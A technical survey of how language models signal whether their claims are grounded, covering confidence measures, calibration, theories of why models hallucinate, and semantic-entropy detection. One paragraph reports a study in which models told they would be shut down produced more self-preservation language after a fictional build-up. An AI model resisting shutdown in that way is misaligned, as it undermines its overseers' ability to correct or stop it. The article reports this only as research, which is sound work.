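# Marking grounded and ungrounded claims in language model output: architectural changes compared with detection, fine-tuning and filtering

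## What it means for a model to represent the status of its claims

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, and what it retains is stored in the network's numerical weights. Researchers call this parametric knowledge. People now use these models as sources of fact, but the text they produce does not reliably show where a statement came from or how far a reader should trust it. A growing body of research tries to add this information by checking the output, retraining the model or changing part of the network's architecture.

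Suppose a visitor to Sweden pastes a boat company's leaflet into a model and asks about the trip. The model answers, "The boat leaves Lidköping at 9:40 and crosses Vänern, the largest lake in Sweden. It entered service in 1934." The departure time is in the leaflet. The lake's rank is not, but it appears many times in the training text. The year is in neither, and the model has filled in a plausible one. All three claims have the same assured tone, but they differ in epistemic status, meaning how well founded each one is. The first was read from a source, the second was recalled with confidence, and the third was guessed.

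The year is a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, but notes that others use the word for any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. If the boat did enter service in 1934, the model's guess is a hallucination only under the broader definition, though the visitor had no more reason to rely on it than if it were wrong. The paper also uses a common distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt (a departure time of 10:40, for example), and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world.

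When asked for Kalai's birthday and told to reply only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts. The true date is in autumn. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call this kind of error a confabulation, an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They distinguish it from an error that a model repeats every time because its training data contained a common misconception.

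A grounded claim is supported by an identifiable source that the system consulted or can point to. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) turns this into a test for human raters, who work out what a response asserts without looking at the cited document and then judge whether the document supports all of it. The claim about the 9:40 departure passes this test, but the claim about the lake's rank fails even though it is true, because the leaflet never mentions it.

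A claim can also count as grounded because a document supports it, even if the document played no part in producing it. If the leaflet had described Vänern as Sweden's largest lake, the model could still have produced the phrase from its weights, and the sentence would read the same either way. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) is named after this problem, which is that a monitor that sees only the output cannot distinguish reading from recall when both produce the same text. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) likewise treats an answer's origin and its support in a document as separate questions, since the document and the model's memory may agree.

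### What a token's probability measures

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and appends it, and the process starts again with the longer text. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

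Token probability is the only usual confidence signal that exists by construction, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out. The others have to be obtained by questioning the model or interpreting its behaviour. Showing users the probabilities is not enough, because a low probability can reflect a choice of wording instead of doubt about a fact, as *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) explains. If a model writes that Vänern is the largest lake in Finland and gives "Finland" a probability of 5%, the low number is a useful warning. But if it writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes" and gives "lakes" 5%, the number means only that "landscapes", "cities" and many other words would have fitted too.

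The probability a model assigns to a sentence measures how likely that wording is, given the text so far. A falsehood repeated on thousands of web pages can therefore score higher than an obscure truth. Even when the facts are not in doubt, the model divides probability among different ways of stating them. Asked for the capital of France, for example, a model might give "Paris" 50%, "It's Paris" 30%, "The capital of France is Paris" 15% and "Rome" 5%. No single wording gets more than half the probability, although the three that mean Paris total 95%.

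Grouping answers by meaning partly fixes this. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, had a second model reduce each to a short form, and took the share of the most common one as the model's confidence. In base models, which have gone through pretraining only, that share closely matched the frequency of correct answers. They attribute the match to the training objective. If a model were 70% confident on questions where it was right 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from its most common answers would lower its training loss, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. This explanation applies only if the model can in effect predict which answer it will give before it writes the first word. The theory therefore doesn't predict a match for models that reason step by step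 first, and in the experiments step-by-step reasoning did break the match, as did the reinforcement learning that turns a base model into an assistant. The assistants people use may therefore have lost a signal that their base models had. Only part of the argument is fully proved, and the rest is conjecture with experimental support.

### Consistency, a source, and the world

A mark that reads "fairly sure" needs something to be right or wrong about. One candidate is the model's own consistency. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, define a model's confidence in an assertion A by sampling k further answers and counting contradictions:

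conf(A) = 1 − (number of sampled answers that contradict A) / k

The confidence can be calculated without knowing anything about boats. If ten more samples all give 9:40 as the departure time, the confidence is 1. If eight of the ten contradict 1934, it is 0.2.

Agreement between samples also cannot catch a mistake that the model makes every time. A model whose training text often called Vänern the largest lake in Europe could repeat this in every sample, with a confidence of 1, though Ladoga and Onega in Russia are larger. Checking against a named source fails when the source is wrong. If the leaflet misprints the boat's departure time, "leaves at 9:40" is grounded in the leaflet but false. Checking a claim against the world requires evidence independent of both the model and the document, and finding it takes a lot of work for obscure facts.

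Yona and colleagues base much of their argument on the difference between a model's internal state and the external world. Faithful uncertainty means wording whose degree of doubt matches how consistently the model would give the same answer. They consider it achievable in principle because it depends only on the internal state. Readers will still take "I am sure" as a statement about the external world, so a system whose wording reflects only consistency ought to make that clear.

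### Missing knowledge and open questions

Statisticians divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, which more data or a better model could supply. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the subject. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives two examples of it in language, a question with several equally valid answers and a phrase with more than one meaning. In the lakes example, the doubt about "Finland" is mostly epistemic and the doubt about "lakes" is mostly aleatoric.

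Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, find this division too coarse, because asking the user what they meant can reduce the uncertainty in an ambiguous question. They separate gaps in knowledge, variety among valid answers, and ambiguity in the question, and built 539 sets of three related questions to isolate each. One set might contain a question with a single answer, a request to name either of the two main factions in the English Civil War, and a version with too little context for anyone to answer without clarification.

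Goloburda and colleagues then ran 16 methods of estimating uncertainty on five models. Their score measures how much the remaining answers improve as a system rejects the most doubtful ones, with 0 for random rejection and 1 for a perfect ordering. Every method scored lower on questions with several valid answers than on single-answer questions. The best method fell from 0.644 to 0.392, and the score for asking the model to state its confidence fell from 0.611 to 0.262. Methods based on probability do worse because N equally good answers each get about 1/N of the probability, so measured uncertainty grows with log N even if the model lacks no knowledge. On ambiguous questions, measured uncertainty was too low. The models almost never asked for clarification. They chose one reading and answered it consistently, so these questions looked less uncertain than ones the models got wrong. The study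 tested no reasoning models, so the size of the effect in those models is unknown.

A system cannot determine from a single confidence number whether to look something up, ask the user, or just answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstention (declining to answer) for aleatoric uncertainty, and retrieval or more training for epistemic uncertainty. Abstention suits a question nobody could answer, but it makes little sense when a user asks for the name of an animal that lives in the desert, because any valid example will do.

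### Where developers can intervene

An architectural change alters what the network computes, stores or can output. Examples are a new token that stands for "I don't know", an added module, and an external memory that the network uses during training. Fine-tuning keeps the structure and adjusts the weights, using new examples or rewards that teach the model to decline or to state its confidence. Developers can also leave the weights alone and either read signals from inside the running network or filter the finished text. A filter blocks, removes or flags output whose score passes a threshold. Yona and colleagues use a simpler split between training-time and inference-time methods, but it does not show whether the network gains a new way to carry the signal.

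Two techniques are hard to classify. The first is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's internal activations. Ahdritz and colleagues trained probes to pick out tokens where a model's uncertainty was epistemic. They left the model unchanged, so this counts as detection after the fact. Feeding the probe's output back into the network would change the architecture, and using it as a reward would change the training. The second is an external gate that compares each claim with a database and releases only what the database supports. The gate only filters the network's output, and the text generator behind it still produces unsupported claims as freely as before. For the user, though, the system as a whole can no longer output an unsupported claim, which is a substantial structural change.

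### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers need to grade any confidence signal, and two properties are easy to confuse, calibration and discrimination. Calibration measures how closely stated confidence matches the share of correct answers at that confidence, so about 80% of all answers marked 80% should be right. Discrimination measures how well the score separates correct answers from wrong ones.

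Yona and colleagues show the difference with a system that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and gets 60% of them right. The system is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores are useless for finding errors, because any threshold withholds either every answer or none.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often that bet wins. Suppose three correct answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5, as does the constant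 0.6 if ties count as half a win. Halving all five confidences leaves the AUROC at 0.83 but makes them badly calibrated, because their average drops to 33% while 60% of the answers are right.

The Brier score, another common measure, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong; lower is better. The constant 0.6 scores 0.24, because the Brier score penalises confidence that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, which a pure calibration measure would not. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) used it to grade the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 private questions. Scores ran from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Developers rarely publish such figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model releases,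 including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results, though they present the review as an illustration and may have missed isolated cases.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores whether scores match how often answers are correct, but Yona and colleagues give priority to discrimination, which AUROC measures. Much of the disagreement depends on how the score is used. A person deciding whether to act on an answer marked "80%" needs such answers to be right about 80% of the time. A filter that withholds the most doubtful answers uses only the order of the scores, so calibration doesn't help it.

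### The cost of withholding doubtful answers

Utility cost is the share of correct answers that a system loses when it withholds answers to reduce errors. Yona and colleagues estimated this cost in a simulation of 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong. They drew confidence scores for correct and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, chosen to resemble the confidence profile that Nakkiran and colleagues had measured, and adjusted the scores until they were nearly perfectly calibrated. The scores had an AUROC of 0.71. They then gradually raised the confidence threshold for answering and counted the answers that remained.

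Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% discarded 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or above. Published methods mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions, according to the same paper.

The paper's appendix defines the error rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all questions, including those the system declines to answer. The following figures use this definition for 100 questions, of which the model would get 75 right and 25 wrong if it answered them all.

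| AUROC | Correct answers lost | Correct answers left | Wrong answers left | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 36 | 5 | 12% |
| 0.85 | about 28% | 54 | 5 | 8% |
| 0.95 | under 5% | more than 71 | 5 | 6 to 7% |

At an AUROC of 0.71, the user receives 41 answers, and about one in eight of them is wrong. A person reading "5% errors" would probably expect one in twenty. If errors were held to 5% of the answers given, the system would withhold roughly 97% of the correct ones, according to a calculation from the two published distributions. That figure depends heavily on the exact shape of the curves at the top end, and real models will differ. The 52% also comes from assumed distributions, not from measurements of a deployed system.

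The simulation still helps readers judge claims of progress. A developer can report fewer hallucinations just by raising the threshold, which moves the system along the same curve and loses correct answers. Yona and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish the whole curve and to show that their method keeps more correct answers than the baseline at the same error rate.

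## Whether the fault lies in architecture, training incentives or the interface

Researchers disagree about why language models state guesses as facts, and whether a system can do better than raising its confidence threshold depends on the cause. Kalai and colleagues blame training and testing that reward guesses. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology*, reply that hallucination follows from the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, whatever the rewards. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, focus on the interface and argue that a user who receives only text cannot reliably tell an honest answer from a plausible invention.

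### Errors that begin in pretraining

Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained base model should make errors even if its training text contains none. Their proof compares writing with an easier job, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Let V be the set of plausible valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| for their sizes. Half the items in the sorting test come from the training text, so they are valid, and half are random picks from E. Any language model can take the test by marking a statement as valid when it assigns it a probability above 1/|E|. If err_iiv is the share of items that the model sorts wrongly (the letters stand for "is it valid"), then the share of errors in its own output, err, obeys

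err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

A model can misclassify statements in two ways, and both lead it to write errors. If it marks an error as valid, it has given that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes the error more than twice as often as the error appears in the test, where its share is 1/(2|E|). If it marks valid statements as errors, it has given each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|, which adds up to very little. But a calibrated model must give everything at or below this threshold as much total probability as those valid statements have in the training text, so the rest must go to errors.

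Pretraining keeps δ small because it should already have made any simple rescaling that lowers the training loss, as in the argument by Nakkiran and colleagues. The proof covers any system fitted to the distribution of a body of text, so it doesn't depend on transformers or even on next-word prediction.

Sorting is hardest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and nothing in the name helps. For such facts Kalai and colleagues derive a floor that holds with a probability of at least 99%:

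err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of examples that answer a question that the training text answers only once. It is based on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. In that method, the share of items seen once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthdays appear only once, then about 20% of future birthday statements will concern people whose birthdays never appeared there. A calibrated model will still give dates for these people, nearly all of them wrong.

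With a billion examples, the two middle terms are about half a percentage point each, so the floor is about 19% minus δ. With a million examples, it falls to about 8%. The floor is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve. Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm that memorises every answer it has seen, guesses evenly on the rest, and has an error rate of about sr. These results assume that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training text. Kalai and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic, but they expect more errors when it fails.

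### Whether a model that can abstain must hallucinate

Some theorists have claimed that hallucination is inevitable, but their proofs rest on different assumptions. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved an earlier version of the singleton floor for calibrated models, in a setting with no prompts and no way to answer "I don't know". Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) proved a limit on computation. As Mason and Anand summarise it, the result covers all computable functions, so the model would have to handle any question whose answer some program could work out. Kalai and colleagues review other work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

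Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their system has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and it answers only stored questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and sums such as 3 + 8. It replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. By the first inequality above, it must be badly calibrated as a model of text, with a large δ, but an assistant doesn't need to reproduce the statistics of its training text. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. OpenAI's summary of the paper explains that hallucination is avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

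Some readers have drawn the opposite conclusion. The paper is the first reference in *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, a university research guide from IIT Library, yet the librarians write that hallucinations are inevitable.

However, the counterexample doesn't prove much about usefulness, because a system that always replies "I don't know" would pass the same test. None of these theorems quantifies how many correct answers a general-purpose assistant would lose by abstaining.

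### Tests that reward guessing

Developers could teach a base model to admit ignorance during the further training that turns it into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of correctly guessing the year a boat entered service will therefore score higher on average if it guesses than if it admits it doesn't know.

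"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model that finds nothing conclusive still does better on these tests by answering than by abstaining.

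The paper's proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which would put the break-even point at two thirds.) If a model is 60% sure, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. Under ordinary grading, the expected score at 60% would be 0.6 points for guessing and 0 for abstaining.

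Penalizing wrong answers is an old practice, and some national exams use it. Kalai and colleagues add that the penalty should be stated in the question and that established benchmarks should adopt it, since separate hallucination tests attract little attention. When the penalty is stated, one model can do best at every threshold t by answering exactly when its chance of being right exceeds t, whereas hidden penalties favor a cautious model on some tests and a bold one on others. The peer-reviewed version in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), keeps the proposal under the name "open rubric" evaluations.

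The arithmetic is sound, but it describes what a model optimised for such tests ought to do. Kalai and colleagues did not train one to see how much would change, and their co-author Santosh Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk. It is therefore unclear how far leaderboards have caused the assured tone of present models. A scoring rule can also only train a model to act on whatever signal of correctness it has, not supply information it lacks. If that signal is weak, a model that abstains will still withhold many correct answers, as in the simulation by Yona and colleagues.

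### Whether transformers carry any signal to act on

In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) think that the architecture lacks what training incentives would need to work. They start from the philosopher Martin Heidegger's view that people understand things as part of a lived world with a past and a future, moods and concerns. In a transformer, they argue, words relate only to other words. They imagine a user telling a model that Aristotle learned about celestial motion from Galileo and asking how this influenced his philosophy. The model may well write the essay, because the two names occur in similar contexts, although Aristotle lived many centuries earlier. They concede that the same model often gives the right dates when someone asks for them directly, and that current models are less likely to fall for this example.

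Ackermann and Emanuilov's December paper uses the argument against Kalai and colleagues. They write that a low token probability reflects a lack of precedent in the training text and has nothing to do with recognising ignorance. In their view, a transformer cannot withhold an answer because it must always produce a next token. When it writes "I don't know", it is repeating a phrase it learned from similar contexts.

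If a network can learn to write "I don't know" in some contexts, then having to produce a token does not prevent it from abstaining. Training could attach the phrase to the questions the network will get wrong if something inside the network differs between those questions and the ones it will get right.

The term "epistemic state" is ambiguous here. A philosopher may mean a belief about the world, held by something to which the world matters. Neither paper contains an experiment that could show whether transformers have such beliefs. A developer who wants a model to abstain needs only a quantity inside the network that correlates with being right, and that quantity can be useful even if the model has no beliefs.

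Such quantities exist. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Kadavath and others (2022) in which a model's internal activations carried information that predicted factual accuracy, and probes trained by Ahdritz and colleagues support the same conclusion. These signals are far from perfect, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that a transformer has no internal basis for deciding when to abstain.

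Ackermann and Emanuilov's evidence doesn't bear on this narrower question. Their September paper presents seven GPT-4 outputs, one for each category it draws from Heidegger. In one, the prompt puts a flashlight in a drawer and the model answers that it is on the shelf. In another, a woman sitting alone in the dark thinks about her gas bill, which is odd in tone but not a false claim. Ackermann and Emanuilov also tested how twelve models responded to a statement that the models would be shut down, with ten trials in each of three conditions. A fictional build-up increased self-preservation language in ten of the twelve, and a reminder that the model has no self reduced it in most. This test measures role-play, and its results would look the same whether or not the models carried a usable signal about their factual errors.

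In December, Ackermann and Emanuilov relied mainly on their Licensing Oracle, an external gate that let no false answers through on two datasets. Such a gate would block false claims from any source, including a person, so its success is not evidence about what the network contains. They also report that false answers persisted after prompting and fine-tuning had made the model aware that it could abstain. This is evidence against a complete cure by those particular methods, but Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that incentives may reduce how often models guess. In their September paper, they recommend research on training objectives that reward abstaining. The remaining dispute is whether incentives can eliminate hallucination, but the proposal by Kalai and colleagues would be worthwhile even if incentives only reduced it.

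Network design causes some errors. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an older type that predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it cannot choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind" and must be wrong at least half the time over the two sentences. A newer example is DeepSeek-V3, which in ten trials counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out and finds the one D. The singleton floor, however, applies to any design, so replacing the transformer with another network trained to match the same text would not change it.

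### Two proofs about honesty under limited information

Mason and Anand count a model as epistemically honest, within a margin ε, if it gives the answer with probability at least 1 − ε when a question has one, and abstains with at least that probability when it has none. Their example question is what a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto concluded about mitochondrial decay. The study exists in world A, but there is no such researcher in world B.

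A model that sees only the question has the same answer probabilities in both worlds. With ε = 0.1, an honest model must give the study's conclusion 90% of the time in world A and abstain 90% of the time in world B. These probabilities add up to 180%, so no such model can do both. The same contradiction arises for any ε below 0.5, because 2 × (1 − ε) is then more than 1. Mason and Anand call this representational impossibility.

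The proof is valid, but little follows from it, because it assumes that nothing in the model depends on which world it is in. A real model's weights depend on text that people wrote in one particular world. If Yamamoto's study exists and other people discuss it, a model trained in world A will differ from one trained in world B, and the theorem does not apply to the pair. The theorem does apply where the training text would be the same in both worlds, which is close to the case of unseen facts that Kalai and colleagues had already analysed.

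The proof also doesn't depend on the interface. Given the same weights and question, a network produces the same token probabilities in both worlds, so showing them to the user wouldn't help. Giving the model access to documents could help, and Mason and Anand agree.

Their learnability theorem therefore starts with a model that does see documents, and limits the supervisor instead. The supervisor rewards answers but has a fixed budget for checking them. Suppose the model gives a plausible conclusion for Yamamoto's study, and checking it would require more than the budget allows. The supervisor sees the same question and the same unverified answer in both worlds, so it gives the same reward. The learning algorithm gets no signal to teach it to answer in world A and abstain in world B.

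This is a good reason not to reward answers that nobody has checked, but it does not show that training can't produce honesty. Developers can train a model on questions whose answers they know, and the model may stay honest on questions that nobody checks. Mason and Anand's machine-checked proof establishes only that the updates are identical. They acknowledge that their further conclusion, that no learning algorithm can converge on honest behaviour, rests on an informal argument. They also restrict the result to supervision during deployment and exclude training data that people prepare offline with time to check, which is hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere that the result holds for any training procedure.

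Adding judges doesn't help if each one receives only the previous judge's verdict, because a verdict cannot contain more information than the answer it is based on. This result doesn't apply to a judge that returns to the original answer and looks up its sources.

### Stated confidence, entropy and fabricated citations

The measurements in the same paper are more useful for a developer. Mason and Anand asked models from four families how confident they were in their answers and got AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36. Values below 0.5 mean the models tended to report more confidence in fabrications than in correct answers. Reversing the ranking would give 0.64 to 0.72, which suggests that text carries more information than their argument allows. They do not report how many questions they used. The result also may not hold for larger models, since the models in *ConfidenceBench* differed widely.

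Their preferred signal is token entropy, which measures how widely the network spreads probability over its vocabulary at each step:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v. H is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads. Mason and Anand put 200 questions to four models with 4 to 8 billion weights each, which gave 800 responses. Half the questions had known answers, and the rest had none because they concerned invented people, fabricated citations or future events.

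Entropy separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a pooled AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.63 for response length, a feature of the text alone. This figure isn't directly comparable with scores for detecting wrong answers, because a correct reply that no such person exists still counts on the unanswerable side. On five further models, the largest with 671 billion weights, the AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.88, with entropy calculated from only the five most probable tokens at each step.

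Mason and Anand are inconsistent about whether fabrications have low or high entropy. Their background section and the caption to a chart of the entropy distributions say fabrications have low entropy. In another chart, an ordinary fact has a low average entropy of about 0.13, and a plausible fabrication has high entropy. The rest of the paper makes sense only if high entropy indicates fabrication. They describe citations as a reversal because models produce invented references with low entropy and real ones with higher entropy, which would not be a reversal if all fabrications had low entropy. They also say that confident correct answers have low entropy.

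They explain the reversal by saying that a model can fluently produce the form of a reference, a surname and a year, without retrieving anything, but is more uncertain about the details of a real reference. A filter based on entropy would then flag genuine citations more often than invented ones. Mason and Anand check citations separately, by looking up whether the source exists.

They also tested how much these signals help a reviewer who can check only some of the answers. Without checks, 75.8% of the responses were acceptable, meaning correct or rightly withheld. The table shows the acceptable share after a reviewer checked the most suspect answers and replaced fabrications with abstentions.

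| Share of answers checked | Chosen by length | Chosen by entropy | Chosen by entropy, with citation lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.2% | 81.7% | 81.1% |
| 20% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| 30% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 91.8% |

Checking a random 30% and fixing every error found would bring the figure to about 83%, so both length and entropy help. Entropy beats word count by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points, a modest gain for a signal meant to overcome the limits of text.

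Mason and Anand argue that entropy is harder to fake than wording, because standard training cannot change it without affecting correctness. Results from Nakkiran and colleagues cast some doubt on this, since reinforcement learning broke the match between how often a model gave an answer and how often that answer was correct. Mason and Anand also expect entropy to become less useful as models learn to decline questions, because a learned refusal has low entropy, just as a confident correct answer does.

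Mason and Anand's case about the interface is strongest on access. Early commercial interfaces returned token probabilities with the text, but Mason and Anand report that current frontier and reasoning models typically return only the text. An outside developer cannot compute entropy for those models, however well it works, and only the provider can decide to release the probabilities.

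## Semantic entropy: detecting confabulation by sampling several answers

A developer who receives only text from a model can ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) turned this check into a method called semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in *Nature* in 2024, and later research on detecting errors after the fact often starts from their paper. The method is meant to detect confabulations, which tend to vary from one sample to the next, and it leaves the model's weights and architecture unchanged.

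### From ten answers to one number

The software samples several answers to a question (ten in the main experiments), changing only the random seed, and groups them by meaning. Two answers share a group if each entails the other, so that if either is true, the other must be too. The question counts as context, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together when the question asks for France's capital. Another language model judges entailment. To save work, the software compares each new answer only with the first member of each existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. It then computes the entropy over the groups:

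SE(x) = −Σ P(Cᵢ | x) log P(Cᵢ | x)

Here x is the question and P(Cᵢ | x) is the probability of group i. The standard version adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group and rescales the totals to sum to 1. It averages log-probabilities per token so that long answers don't look improbable just because of their length. Farquhar and colleagues admit that this correction has little theoretical justification. A discrete version needs only the text of the answers and estimates P(Cᵢ | x) as the share of samples in group i.

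Suppose the visitor to Sweden asks when the boat entered service, and of ten samples six say 1934, three say 1928 and one says 1951. With natural logarithms, the discrete version gives

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

If all ten answers give 1934, they form one group with probability 1, and the entropy is 0. Ten different years would give an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30. Different wordings of the same year don't change these figures, but they can raise the token entropy that Mason and Anand used.

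The result depends on how strictly the software groups the answers. When LLaMA 2 answered a question about the launch of BSkyB's digital service, some samples gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The software put the two dates in separate groups and flagged a confabulation, although every answer was right.

### Results on short answers and biographies

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion weights, on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics. This gave 30 combinations of model and task, with 400 test questions per task. They withheld the background passages supplied with some questions because the models made too few errors to study when given them. For each question, they also took one answer at a low temperature, a setting that favours the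 most probable tokens, and used GPT-4 to compare it with a reference answer.

Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy without grouping scored 0.691. Asking the model whether its answer was true, a method called P(True), scored 0.698, and a probe scored 0.687. All these models are now old, but semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 for every family and size.

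The test counted every wrong answer, including errors that a model repeats each time, so 0.790 understates how well the method detects confabulations alone. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that confabulations were a main kind of error, because the probe did worse even though it could in principle learn to spot other kinds. This inference is indirect, since the probe may have done badly for other reasons, such as having only 400 training questions per task.

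Refusing the most uncertain questions made the remaining answers more accurate. Farquhar and colleagues measured accuracy at every refusal rate and summarised it as the area under the curve. Semantic entropy beat all the baselines on this measure. But an operator can't tell from an average over every rate how many correct answers they would lose by setting a particular accuracy target. The simulation by Yona and colleagues suggests that cutting errors to 5% at an AUROC of 0.79 would mean discarding between 28% and 52% of correct answers.

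Longer texts need extra steps, because two samples of a biography may differ only in which facts they mention. The researchers had a model split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 separate claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, the model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the average entropy over the six questions. This discrete version had a higher AUROC than P(True), but after the most suspect 20% of claims were rejected, the text left by P(True) was slightly more accurate. At that rejection rate, even a perfect detector would have raised accuracy only from 70% to 88%, because it could have removed just 30 of the 45 false claims.

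### The cost of extra answers

For a short question, the system generates eleven answers instead of one and compares the meanings of ten of them. If all ten differ, it must compare 45 pairs in both directions, which takes up to 90 entailment checks. A biography with seven claims needs about 130 extra answers.

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) reached the same detection quality with 59% of the samples on average. Simple counting is unreliable with few samples. For example, a meaning with a 5% probability has a 60% chance of not appearing among ten answers. The paper's method starts with an initial estimate of how the model spreads probability over meanings, updates it with each sample, and stops sampling when the entropy estimate is precise enough, so difficult questions receive more samples. It also uses the fact that a meaning must be at least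 as probable as the sampled sentences that express it. If the model gives the sentence "It's Paris" a probability of 90%, all other meanings share at most 10%, so even one sample is informative. This works only if the provider releases token probabilities.

To save computation, Kossen and others (2024) trained probes to predict from a single answer whether semantic entropy would be high or low, as *ShED-HD* (2025) describes. A developer needs access to the network itself to use these probes.

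In *OpenHalDet* (2026), Li, Fang and colleagues compared 16 detectors, including semantic entropy, on 17 datasets under the same conditions. They found that gathering evidence often takes most of the resources a detector uses, and that how well a detector works depends on the task and the model. An average such as 0.79 therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a detector will work in a new application.

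### Errors that every sample repeats

When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, all the samples fall into one group and the entropy is 0. No correct answer can score lower, so semantic entropy should do no better than guessing at telling these errors from correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't address such errors. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy has the same weakness, since its training labels mark repeated errors as low in entropy.

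Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called the model's wrong main answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning as that answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. P(True) scored 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent errors, and probes were also less accurate on these errors.

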